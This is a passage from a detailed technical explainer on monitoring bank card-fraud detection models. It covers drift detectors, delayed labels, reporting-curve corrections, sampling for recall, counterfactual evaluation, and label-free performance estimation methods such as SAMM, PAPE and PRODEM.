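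The number of flagged payments needs its own monitor, because a change that is trivial as a share of all payments can double the reviewers' work. If 3,000 cases arrive in a day, 500 customers will wait until the next day for a decision, so 3,000 might be a sensible upper limit. A lower limit is also useful, because a fall to 2,000 could mean that thieves have found a way around the model. Counting online and shop cases separately would reveal a fall in one that a rise in the other would hide. The bank should also count the payments that each hand-written rule blocks, because a new rule can affect customers without changing the scores.

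Monitoring scores just below the threshold could give some warning before the reviewers' work grows. The bank flags payments that score above 0.25, so it might track the share of payments that score between 0.20 and 0.25. This wouldn't detect a new kind of fraud that the model scores at 0.01, and neither would any other monitor of the scores unless the fraud was very common.

That leaves PSI with a modest role. It can rank features by how much they have shifted, so that someone investigating an alert knows which to look at first. For the few features that have the most influence on the score, and for the markers of missing values, the bank is better off with limits in plain units, such as "the online share has moved by more than three percentage points from the same weekday". (Each extra monitor adds its own false alarms, which the bank has to consider when it decides who should receive the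 alerts.)

### Feedzai's SAMM

Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, tried to avoid fixed limits altogether. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, describe a system called SAMM that the company built to detect sudden changes over hours or days, before labels arrive. It watches the model's scores and measures change with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

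JS = ½ Σ bᵢ log₂(bᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ cᵢ log₂(cᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (bᵢ + cᵢ) / 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that a randomly drawn payment's score bin gives about which of the two windows the payment came from, when each window is equally likely. It is 0 bits if the windows have the same distribution and 1 bit if they have no bins in common. Unlike PSI, it stays finite when a bin is empty. It is only about 0.0003 bits for the doubling of flagged payments, so it also responds very little to large relative changes in rare bins.

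SAMM works as follows:

1. It keeps a histogram of scores for the most recent payments, by default as many as arrive in half a day, and another for the payments just before them, by default three days' worth. At the example bank that would be 500,000 and 3,000,000 payments.
2. With every new payment, it recalculates the divergence between the two histograms. The result is a continuous signal.
3. It estimates the 95th percentile of all past values of the signal and raises an alarm when the signal goes above that. Storing every past value would take too much memory, so SAMM keeps only the edges of a fixed number of bins and moves them slightly after each value to keep the estimated counts equal.
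4. After an alarm, it trains a second model, with 50 small decision trees, to tell the recent payments from the earlier ones. The features that this model relies on most are the likeliest explanation for the change.
5. It sends a report with the ten or so most important features and the 100 payments most typical of the new window. A chart shows how the signal changes as SAMM removes the most typical payments, compared with removing payments at random. If those payments caused the alarm, removing them should lower the signal faster.

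If a feature such as a counter always rises with time, the second model could use it to separate the windows perfectly without learning anything about the change. SAMM therefore excludes features that are strongly related to time.

The percentile lets SAMM adjust to how noisy each model's scores are, but it also puts about 5% of past signal values above the limit, even if nothing important happened. An alarm means only that the scores are changing more than they usually do. The same signal can rise because of a popular sale, a fraud attack or a broken data feed. Pinto and colleagues note that a sale calls for a looser model, an attack for a stricter one, and a broken feed for a software repair.

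SAMM was tested on five datasets containing over 22 million real transactions. Three came from different regions of an on-demand transport company, and two from an online merchant. Ten data scientists, two for each dataset, received ten reports each. Of these 100 reports, 52 described alarms and 48 described quiet periods when the signal was close to zero. Without knowing which were which, the data scientists scored from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the alarm was real and how clearly they could see a pattern. They then saw the chart of removed payments and scored again how sure they were that the alarm was real.

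Ratings were generally higher for alarms than for quiet periods. For each comparison, the table shows the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of report deserved the same ratings.

| Question | All reports | Transport company | Online merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the alarm real? | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| Is there a clear pattern? | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
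| Is the alarm real, given the chart? | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Without the chart, the data scientists could tell alarms from quiet periods at the transport company, but not reliably at the merchant. Pinto and colleagues suspect that their own settings were part of the cause. They had lowered the merchant's limit to the 85th percentile because they expected more incidents there, which probably produced more false alarms. In one of the merchant's regions, the signal peaked when a new model went into service and then settled below its earlier level, so the reduced limit suited the later period but was too low for the earlier one.

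The strong results with the chart are less impressive than they look. In a quiet period the signal is already near zero, so removing payments can't lower it much. The data scientists could therefore tell from the chart whether SAMM had raised an alarm, which may partly explain their higher ratings.

More fundamentally, the ratings are opinions about whether something unusual happened, and nobody checked them against a record of real attacks or faults. The test therefore can't show how many incidents SAMM missed or how quickly it detected the others. It compared alarms only with the quietest periods, which should be the easiest to distinguish from alarms, and didn't include a simpler monitor such as a count of flagged payments. It also doesn't show how SAMM handles strong daily or weekly patterns. Pinto and colleagues suggest building the earlier window from the same hours on previous days,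 but they didn't need this for their data and left it for later work.

### Changes without harm and harm without changes

The main objection to all of these methods is that they don't measure what the bank wants to know, which is whether the model has become worse at finding fraud. A change in inputs or scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a decline. In their review, Naveed and colleagues also caution that a shift in a model's predictions doesn't by itself show that its performance has fallen.

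*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) supports half of the objection. Rabanser and his colleagues altered two collections of images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects and animals, by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, and compared ways of detecting the change. Running a KS test on each of the classifier's outputs worked best overall. With 100 altered images it detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 36% for tests on the raw pixels, and with 10,000 images, 79% compared with 72%. This is decent evidence for monitoring scores, at least for images.

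But some of the shifts they detected were harmless. In one test, the original images showed objects from one side and the new ones showed the same objects from the other. This difference was easily detected, but the classifier was just as accurate. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which were supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which didn't affect accuracy either. Similarly, more than half of the features in Ozechi's card-payment data shifted without a significant loss in the classifier's performance.

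Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. A second model picks out the examples that look most typical of the new data, as in SAMM, and people label them. If the deployed classifier does badly on these examples, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the examples. The method is harder to use for fraud because fraud is so rare. If the bank's reviewers checked 200 unusual new payments and fraud was no more common among them than usual, they would expect to find 0.4 frauds, which is far too few to judge whether the model can still recognise fraud.

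The other half of the objection is that a model can get worse while its inputs stay the same. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) used a survey about mental health in the technology industry to train a classifier that predicted whether a person had sought treatment. The classifier relied heavily on one answer, whether the person's mental health interfered with work. They then fitted equations to the survey to generate artificial responses, and weakened the link between that answer and treatment in 20 steps, up to a total of 50%. This simulated people still having trouble at work but increasingly dealing with it on their own. The mix of answers stayed the same, and only their relation to treatment changed.

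The classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69. KS tests on the crucial answer detected no change at any step, and neither did a method that checks for changes in how all the features vary together. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated for each of the 22 features, exceeded the alert limit of 0.1 for at least one feature at 14 of the 21 settings. But these alerts gave no useful information about the classifier. They began when the link was only 5% weaker and precision had hardly moved, and the divergence was no higher at the end than it had been then. Lafrance and colleagues attribute the alerts to random variation, which is plausible with 22 features and only 500 responses at each setting.

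This proves that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common. The researchers designed the change to leave the inputs alone, so a monitor of inputs could not detect it. Real changes often affect the inputs too. For example, thieves who adopt a new method usually alter at least some of the amounts, merchants or hours in the data, even if the bank would struggle to notice this among a million payments.

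When the inputs really stay the same, monitoring the scores can't help either, because a fixed model always gives the same score to the same features. In the earlier example of concept drift, where fraud in shops doubled, the bank would still flag 2,500 payments, and every histogram would look the same. The bank could learn of the change only from the reviewers' verdicts and the customers' disputes.

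## Measuring performance when confirmed outcomes are late or missing

Reviewers' verdicts and customers' disputes provide labels without extra work, but each covers only some of the payments. Staff can also check a random sample, which represents all payments but takes a lot of their time.

### What each source of labels leaves out

Reviewers' verdicts arrive before outside notices of fraud. Tax and colleagues report that an investigation takes minutes to days, whereas outside notices take days to weeks. Verdicts cover only flagged payments, and some are wrong. If reviewers wrongly release 5% of the frauds they see, as one of them did with the camera, they confirm 950 frauds a day instead of 1,000, and precision appears to be 38% instead of 40%. Collecting more verdicts won't remove this error, although later disputes will reveal most of it.

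Seeing the model's score may influence the reviewers. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that shows investigators the score of each payment they check. An investigator who sees a very high score may look harder for signs of fraud, which would make the model seem more precise than it is. The bank could test for this by hiding the score in a random sample of cases.

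Customers' disputes reveal frauds that the model missed, but disputes are slow and incomplete. Some cardholders never notice a strange €9 charge, and others dispute purchases they made and forgot. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that companies treat every payment still undisputed after a certain number of days as genuine. If the example bank did this after 30 days, and customers had reported only 60% of missed frauds by then, it would label 400 frauds a day as genuine.

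A random check gives every payment the same chance of selection, so the sample isn't biased towards payments that look suspicious or that customers complain about. The check still depends on the reviewer judging each payment correctly.

None of these sources covers payments that software declines outright.

### Correcting recall for late disputes

The example bank's recall is 50%, but it learns about the 1,000 frauds it misses each day only over several months. Until then recall looks too high. Suppose customers report missed frauds at the following rate:

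| Age of the payments | Missed frauds reported so far | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 200 (20%) | 1,000 / 1,200 = 83% |
| 30 days | 600 (60%) | 1,000 / 1,600 = 62.5% |
| 60 days | 850 (85%) | 1,000 / 1,850 = 54% |
| 90 days | 950 (95%) | 1,000 / 1,950 = 51% |

A chart of recall by payment date would therefore always rise towards the present, and the model would always seem to have improved lately.

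The percentages in the table form a *reporting curve*, which the bank can use to correct the figure:

estimated missed frauds = frauds reported so far / share normally reported by that age

For payments 30 days old, this gives 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 and a recall of 50%. To draw the curve, the bank takes payments from at least six months ago and uses the label arrival times in its log to count how many disputes had arrived by each age. Tax and colleagues mention a more detailed version that uses survival models, which predict the time until an event, to estimate the delay for each payment. They also note that card issuers set a deadline for *chargebacks*, the reversals of disputed payments, so this delay has an upper limit. In 2021 they knew of no research on detecting drift with such a limit.

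The corrected figure can be useful quite early. Recall the thieves behind 500 daily frauds who learn to keep their payments below €300. Missed frauds rise to 1,500 a day, so a week later the bank has 300 disputes for each day's payments, whereas it would still have 200 if those thieves had given up. If frauds are independent, the standard deviation of that count is about 14, so the rise is far too large to be chance. (Customers may be slower to notice smaller frauds, in which case it would take longer to show.)

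The correction fails when reporting habits change. Suppose the bank's app starts notifying customers of every payment, and they now report 80% of missed frauds within 30 days. The bank receives 800 disputes, divides by the old rate of 0.6, and estimates 1,333 missed frauds and a recall of 43%, even though the model is as good as it was before.

A slowdown is more dangerous because it can hide a real decline. If missed frauds rise to 1,333 a day while a backlog at the call centre cuts the share reported within 30 days to 45%, the bank again receives 600 disputes. Its estimated recall stays at 50%, although its true recall has fallen to 43%.

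Counting disputes at two ages helps to distinguish a rise in fraud from faster reporting by customers. When the bank has 800 disputes for payments 30 days old, it can check how many had arrived by day 7. If fraud has risen and customers' habits haven't changed, the number should be about a third, or 267, as usual. If the app has made customers report faster, it might be 400. Estimates from younger payments are also more sensitive to errors in the assumed share of eventual disputes that have already arrived. If the true share at 7 days is 25% instead of 20%, the estimate of recall drops to 44%, whereas a five-point error at 60 days lowers it only to 49%.

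No version of the curve includes frauds that customers never report. If 100 of the 1,000 missed frauds are never reported, the count will level off at 900 and the bank will believe its recall is 53%.

### How many random checks the bank needs

Random checks could find those unreported frauds. The difficulty is how few frauds each day's checking would turn up. For a share p measured on n payments, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

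√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For precision, p is 0.4 and n is 2,500, so one day's verdicts give a standard error of about one percentage point.

If a sample of unflagged payments contains k frauds, the standard error of the estimated total of missed frauds is roughly 1/√k of that total. For a standard error of 20%, the bank needs 25 frauds in the sample. Only about one unflagged payment in 1,000 is fraud, so that takes 25,000 checks, or ten days of work for all 25 reviewers. They would have to leave 25,000 flagged payments unchecked in the meantime. The bank would then estimate 1,000 missed frauds a day, give or take 200, which puts recall between 45% and 56%. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100,000 checks and 40 days.

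The bank could instead give the task to one reviewer, who would finish in 250 working days. That would be fast enough for a yearly test of the reporting curve, but much too slow for an alert.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter far more here than among flagged payments. If reviewers mistake one genuine payment in 1,000 for fraud, the 25,000 checks will produce about 25 false positives in addition to the 25 real frauds, and the estimate will double. The bank would have to confirm every apparent fraud with the cardholder.

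In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues tested whether checking random payments improves a fraud model. They used 12 million card payments over 60 days from the payments company Worldline, and assumed that investigators could make 100 checks a day. Using five of those checks on random payments and training on the results gave significantly worse fraud detection than checking only the 100 riskiest payments. A better method was to check the 100 riskiest and treat 1,000 unchecked payments, picked at random, as genuine. This raised precision by 5.84%, since only about two of the 1,000 would be fraud. The method can't be used to measure recall, because it assumes that the unchecked payments are genuine, which is what the bank needs to find out. A bank should therefore make random checks to measure its recall,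 without expecting them to improve its model.

### Checking more payments where fraud is likelier

The bank can reduce the cost with *stratified sampling*, which means dividing payments into groups and checking some more heavily than others. The score is a natural way to divide them. In 15 days of Worldline's data, Carcillo and colleagues found fraud on 0.13% of all cards, but on 23% of those with scores above 0.95 and 62% of those above 0.99.

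Suppose the example bank's 1,000 missed frauds are spread over the three score bins below the threshold like this:

| Score bin | Payments a day | Missed frauds a day | Checks | Frauds expected in the checks | Payments each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 27,500 | 600 | 2,000 | 44 | 14 |
| Second | 70,000 | 250 | 2,100 | 7.5 | 33 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 150 | 5,700 | 1 | 158 |

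To estimate the total, the bank multiplies each fraud it finds by the number of payments that the check represents. A fraud in the third bin counts as about 14 frauds and one in the lowest bin as 158. The standard error is still about 200, but the bank needs 9,800 checks instead of 25,000, which takes the team four days instead of ten.

This division of the checks gives the smallest error for the effort. The number for each bin is proportional to

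N × √(p × (1 − p))

where N is the number of payments in the bin and p is its fraud rate. The bank doesn't know the fraud rates in advance, but it can estimate them from old disputes. If it gets them wrong, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because the weights depend only on how many payments it checked.

More than half of the checks go to the lowest bin and find about one fraud. If the bank skipped that bin, it could estimate the number of frauds in the other two with the same error of 200 using fewer than 1,700 checks, but it would miss any new kind of fraud that the model scores near zero.

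### Letting some declined payments through

The only way to learn the true outcome of payments that software would decline is to let some of them go ahead. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, does this. Manapat explains the method with invented figures in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*.

Suppose a model scores a million payments from 0 to 100 and would decline the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe lets a random 5% of those, or 5,000, through and waits for disputes. If 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the precision of the declines is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the payments above the threshold were fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through as normal, recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

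Releasing the same share at every score wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. Stripe therefore releases more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the top. Each payment then needs its own weight:

weight = 1 / probability of release

In *inverse-probability weighting*, analysts add up the payments' weights instead of counting the payments. A payment released with a probability of 20% has a weight of 5. The log has to include the probability, the original decision and the action the company took.

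The company can use the same data to test a threshold it has never used. In a small example from Manapat, two released payments scored above 50: a genuine one with a weight of 4 and a fraud with a weight of 5. Another fraud scored 45, so it went through normally and has a weight of 1. With a threshold of 50, precision is 5/9, or 56%, and recall is 5/6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the genuine payment through, because it scored below 62. Precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay the same.

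In Stripe's first chart of these estimates over time, the values varied wildly. If the company releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate changes sharply when one enters or leaves the 90-day window. Manapat also warns that the payments must be independent. A thief whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so the company should make one random choice for the whole session.

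Labels for released payments also arrive late, but the effect differs from that at the example bank. If customers had reported only 60% of frauds so far, Manapat's 4,000 released frauds would appear as 2,400, and measured precision would be 48% instead of 80%. Recall would still be 89%, because the fraud counts above and below the threshold would both be 40% too low. The example bank's recall is distorted because it learns about caught frauds from reviewers and missed ones from customers.

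The main objection is the cost, because the business has to let fraud happen deliberately, as Tax and colleagues point out (they call the released payments a control group). Suppose a hand-written rule at the example bank declines 1,000 payments a day, in addition to the million payments its model handles. The declined payments average €200, and 80% of them are fraud. Releasing 2% of them would let through 16 frauds a day and cost €96,000 over 30 days. In return, the bank could estimate the rule's precision with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. It could save money by releasing small payments more often than large ones, but it couldn't release only small ones, because weighting can't make up for payments that have no chance of release.

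Manapat gives no real figures for Stripe's precision, recall or losses, so outsiders can't judge whether the information was worth its cost. He does give a good reason to collect it. In his example, a company retrains its model after a year on the same amount of data and gets much worse results. Manapat says this is mainly because the first model had blocked most of the fraud that the second needed to learn from, rather than because thieves had adapted.

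### Keeping verdicts and disputes apart

Verdicts and disputes cover such different payments that pooling them can do harm. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues tested this in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), using two sets of payments by European cardholders. One had 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014, and the other had 7.6 million from 44 days beginning in August 2014. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent.

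They simulated a company whose investigators check the 100 riskiest payments each day and which learns all the other labels after seven days. Every day they trained new classifiers, each a random forest of 100 trees, on different sets of labels. They measured each classifier's precision among the 100 payments it ranked riskiest.

| Labels used for training | 2013–14 payments | 2014 payments |
|---|---|---|
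| Verdicts from the past 7 days | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Delayed labels from the 16 days before that | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Both, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 69.7% | 65.7% |

The pooled classifier did worse than the one that used only verdicts, even though it had far more data. A week provides 700 verdicts, while 16 days of delayed labels cover more than two million payments, so the verdicts had little influence on the pooled classifier. Averaging the two classifiers' scores gave the recent verdicts half the weight.

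The separate classifiers' performance also fell less after a sudden change. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from October 2013 to payments from September 2014, average precision fell from 79% before the join to 59% after it. With pooled labels, it fell from 76% to 39%.

The longer study from 2017 used more than 75 million online payments and counted cards instead of payments, because investigators who call a cardholder check all of that card's recent activity. It measured the share of the 100 cards checked each day that thieves had used. On payments from 2014 and 2015, this share averaged 37% for the separate classifiers and 25% for the pooled one.

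These are large gains on real payments, and they appeared in every dataset. But the researchers took the verdicts from labels they already had, so their simulated investigators never made a mistake. They also fixed the delay at 7 days, or 15 in one test. At a bank where disputes take six weeks, delayed labels would be more out of date and verdicts probably even more valuable.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can reverse a result. The classifier trained only on investigators' verdicts was among the best at choosing payments for them to check, but by far the worst on ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks all payments. It had learned to distinguish among suspicious payments but little about ordinary ones. A bank with 25 reviewers should care more about accuracy at the top of the ranking.

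Precision also depends heavily on how much fraud there is, so a fall in daily precision may only mean that there is less fraud. All of the classifiers did best in February 2015, when thieves were using the most cards, and poorly in October 2014, when they were using the fewest. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 compromised ones when only 50 exist, precision is 40%, but the most they could have achieved is 50%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore divide precision by the best possible that day, which gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. They recommend this ratio for comparing designs on old data and plain precision for daily use, because the bank can't calculate the ratio until the disputes have arrived.

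Finally, they tried to correct the bias of the verdicts by giving more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators rarely check. This made precision worse because investigators choose payments that look like fraud, so the correction gave the least weight to the examples the classifier most needed. Stripe's weights are sound because the company itself sets each payment's chance of release.

The example bank should show precision from verdicts and recall from disputes as separate figures, each with its own date.

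### Detecting a fall in precision

Suppose the bank's true precision falls from 40% to 37% and stays there, so the bank catches 75 fewer frauds each day. If cases were independent, daily precision would have a standard deviation of about one point, and a single day at 37% would look suspicious. But frauds arrive in clusters, so assume the standard deviation is two points. A limit three standard deviations below the average is then 34%, and a model with a precision of 37% would stay above it on most days.

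A *sequential change detector* can find such a fall sooner by combining evidence from many days. The *Page–Hinkley test* adds up how far each value falls short of the average:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (average − xₜ − δ))

Here xₜ is today's precision and δ is a small allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, λ. The average includes all values so far, but after a year of data a few bad days barely move it from 40%. With δ at 1.5 points and λ at 6.5 points, the first days of the fall might look like this:

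| Day | Precision | Added to S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 41% | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 36% | +2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 39% | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 35% | +3.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 37% | +1.5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

No day was below 34%, so the simple limit would not have triggered an alert. If daily values are independent and roughly normally distributed, both methods give a false alarm about once every two years. The Page–Hinkley test detects the fall in about five days on average, compared with about 15 for the simple limit.

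DDM, the *drift detection method*, works on single decisions instead of daily figures. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, published it in 2004. After each decision i, it updates the model's error rate so far, pᵢ, and the standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It remembers the values from the moment when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min, and applies two rules:

- Warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
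- Drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

When the second rule applies, the method trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning. If the error rate drops again after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

Because fraud is so rare at the example bank, the overall error rate would suit DDM less well than the share of flagged payments that are genuine. That share rises from 60% to 63% when precision falls to 37%. If DDM has run for 30 normal days, or 75,000 verdicts, it should detect the rise on about the fifth day. After a normal year it would need about 13 days, because it calculates the error rate over the whole period and each new verdict changes the rate less. The bank would therefore have to restart DDM now and then.

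Gama and colleagues tested DDM mainly on artificial data in which half of the examples belonged to each class and the rule for assigning classes changed after every 1,000 examples. With a neural network on one of these datasets, the final error rate was 0.2% with detection and 35% without. Such data pose a much easier problem than card fraud. They also tried DDM on census records, where nothing should have changed. It raised no alarm, but a single dataset is weak evidence about false alarms.

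ADWIN, short for *adaptive windowing*, solves the problem of old data by discarding them. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the older part. In its basic form the limit is

ε = √( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is now the tolerated risk of a false alarm. With 30 normal days in the window and δ = 0.002, the limit drops below three percentage points once 12,500 verdicts have arrived since the fall. That takes five days, about as long as the other two methods. Both DDM and ADWIN treat verdicts as independent, however, so clusters of fraud will cause more false alarms than their formulas promise.

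All three methods are easiest to use when labels arrive promptly and in order. Gama and colleagues state that DDM requires the right answer after each decision. ADWIN needs values in a meaningful order because it looks for a point in time that separates old values from new ones. The Page–Hinkley test works on any series of numbers, but it can't undo the effect of a value that later turns out to be wrong. Reviewers' verdicts nearly meet these conditions.

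Every upheld dispute about an unflagged payment is a missed fraud. If a detector received labels as they arrived, it would therefore get only errors from these payments until the bank declared the undisputed ones genuine months later. The bank should instead wait until each day's payments reach a fixed age, such as 30 days, correct the recall measured on them with the reporting curve, and give the detector that one figure. With a 30-day wait, any alarm will come at least 30 days after the change. To learn of a fall in recall sooner, the bank has to rely on the few disputes that arrive early or estimate performance without new labels.

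## Estimating performance before the labels arrive

Because a calibrated score can be read as a probability, a bank can estimate its model's performance weeks before any customer complains. *Confidence-based performance estimation* does this by adding up scores:

- expected frauds caught = sum of the scores of flagged payments
- expected frauds missed = sum of the scores of all other payments
- expected precision = average score of flagged payments
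- expected recall ≈ expected frauds caught / sum of all scores

The example bank flags 2,500 payments a day. If their average score is 0.40, the bank should expect 2,500 × 0.40 = 1,000 frauds among them, for a precision of 40%. The other 997,500 payments have an average score of just over 0.001, so the bank should expect to miss another 1,000 frauds, for a recall of 50%.

The estimate of recall is much more sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the scores of unflagged payments averaged 0.002, a tenth of a percentage point too high, the bank would expect 1,995 missed frauds and a recall of 33%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that calibrating a model's overall confidence can leave it overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Calibrating each class separately reduced the average estimation error from 6.64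 to 5.81, but the tests used a type of neural network designed for images, so the gain for card payments could be different.

### When a score of 0.40 stops meaning 40%

Now suppose the bank flags the same kinds of payment, with the same scores, but only a quarter of them are fraud, so true precision is 25%. The average score is still 0.40, so the bank still expects 1,000 frauds, but the true number is 625.

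A margin of error doesn't help. If payments are independent, the standard deviation of the expected number of frauds is at most √(2,500 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 24, so the bank would report a precision between 38% and 42%. That range allows for chance, but not for scores that have lost their meaning. The method assumes that

P(fraud | score = s) = s

is true of today's payments as well as of the payments that engineers used for calibration. Concept drift breaks this assumption.

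The estimate can also be too low. In the earlier example of the gang that doubled its activity, the bank flagged 3,500 payments, of which 2,000 were fraud. If all 3,500 scored about 0.40, the bank would expect only 1,400 to be fraud.

Reviewers at the example bank would discover the fall to 25% within a day, so the estimate of precision is more useful as a check on the scores than as a substitute for the reviewers' verdicts. If the average score is 0.40 but reviewers find fraud in 25% of cases, the scores are no longer calibrated, and the bank shouldn't trust its estimate of recall either. A bank that declines payments automatically can't make this check, because it has no verdicts to compare with its scores.

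### Why raw anomaly scores don't work

An anomaly detector's scores are distances, so averaging them can't give an estimate of precision. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them probabilities. A score of 0.999 might mean that a payment is more unusual than 99.9% of payments, not that it has a 99.9% chance of being fraudulent. If the detector flagged the most unusual 0.25% of payments, their average score would be above 0.998 even if nine out of ten of them were honest.

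Engineers need old payments with labels to calculate what share of payments at each distance were fraud, and so turn distances into probabilities. The conversion goes out of date when honest customers start to behave unusually.

Raw scores from a classifier can also be misleading, because engineers often give frauds extra weight in training to make up for their rarity. If each fraud counts 99 times as much as a legitimate payment, the odds come out about 99 times too high, and a payment with a 1% chance of being fraud gets a score of about 0.5. Such scores can still rank payments well, but the bank has to calibrate them before adding them up.

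### Tests on eight datasets

NannyML, a monitoring software company, put these formulas in its open-source library before *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) described them. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) proved that the estimates are right on average if calibration is perfect, and derived margins of error for them. Two of the four researchers work at NannyML.

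They also tested the method on eight public datasets, training a gradient-boosting model on each. They drew 1,000 random samples of 500 cases each from data like those used in training, and another 1,000 from data that had shifted. The table shows true precision and the error of the estimate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Familiar data: precision | Error | Shifted data: precision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
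| ASSISTments | 93.3% | 0.06 | 51.3% | 37.5 |
| Hypertension | 61.8% | 0.84 | 75.3% | 11.4 |
| Income | 75.3% | 0.71 | 82.1% | 6.1 |
| Food stamps | 66.4% | 0.69 | 64.4% | 3.1 |
| College Scorecard | 87.2% | 1.40 | 86.8% | 2.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 62.7% | 0.15 | 65.5% | 2.8 |
| Diabetes | 58.1% | 0.62 | 60.5% | 2.7 |
| Unemployment | 73.2% | 0.51 | 77.2% | 0.4 |

After the shift, the error in estimated precision was about three points or less on five of the eight datasets. But the method failed worst on the only dataset where precision collapsed, where it would presumably have estimated about 89% when the true figure was 51%. The benchmark doesn't establish what kind of shift each dataset contains, so concept drift may or may not be the reason. Calibration had certainly failed, and across all the tests the error in precision correlated at 0.98 with the calibration error.

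Single estimates were less accurate than the table suggests. Kivimäki and colleagues call these figures mean absolute errors, but they are so small compared with the reported spread that they look like averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. For the familiar unemployment data, the error is 0.51 points and the spread is 17 points (two standard deviations). Only 3.4% of those cases are positive, so this is the closest of the eight to fraud. Chance errors would be less of a problem for the example bank, because it flags 2,500 payments a day, whereas a sample of 500 cases contains only a handful of positives.

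### Recalibrating for a new mix of payments

Covariate drift can spoil calibration even if the risk of each kind of payment stays the same. Suppose half of the payments that a model scores 0.4 are electronics orders, of which 60% are fraud, and half are clothing orders, of which 20% are fraud. Overall, 40% of these payments are fraud, so the score is calibrated. If electronics orders grow to three-quarters of the payments with this score, the share of fraud rises to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, but the model still scores them 0.4.

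Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called PAPE. They train a classifier to tell old labelled cases from new unlabelled ones, then give each old case the weight

weight = (number of old cases / number of new cases) × h / (1 − h)

where h is the classifier's probability that the case is new. Old cases that resemble the new data count for more. In the example, each old electronics order gets a weight of 1.5 and each clothes order 0.5, so the weighted share of fraud is 50%. PAPE recalibrates the scores on the weighted cases and then adds them up as before.

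Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data. They trained models on 2015 data, set up the estimation methods on labelled 2016 data, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 for 959 combinations of dataset and model. They report that PAPE gave the best estimates of all the methods they tested, on all three measures of performance. They also say it may fail when there is concept drift or when inputs are of a kind that the old data don't contain. At a bank, purchases by AI agents could be such inputs.

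Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that averaging a model's confidence beat more complex estimators in many tests with artificial covariate drift, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. A bank could reasonably start with this average and add PAPE if the average's estimates turn out to be wrong once the labels arrive.

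### Mastercard's second model

Researchers at Mastercard took a different approach and trained a second model to recognise the fraud model's mistakes. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, call their system PRODEM. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train the fraud model on the first two months of data.
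2. When the labels for the third month have arrived, they run the fraud model on that month and mark each of its decisions as right or wrong.
3. They train the second model on the third month, using the same features. It learns to imitate the fraud model's output and to predict the probability that the fraud model is wrong.
4. They run both models on new payments without labels, and count a predicted error whenever that probability exceeds a limit.
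5. They compare the resulting estimates with a baseline and raise an alert if any has worsened too much.

The fourth step sorts every payment into one of four groups:

| | No error predicted | Error predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Fraud caught | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Genuine payment let through | Missed fraud |

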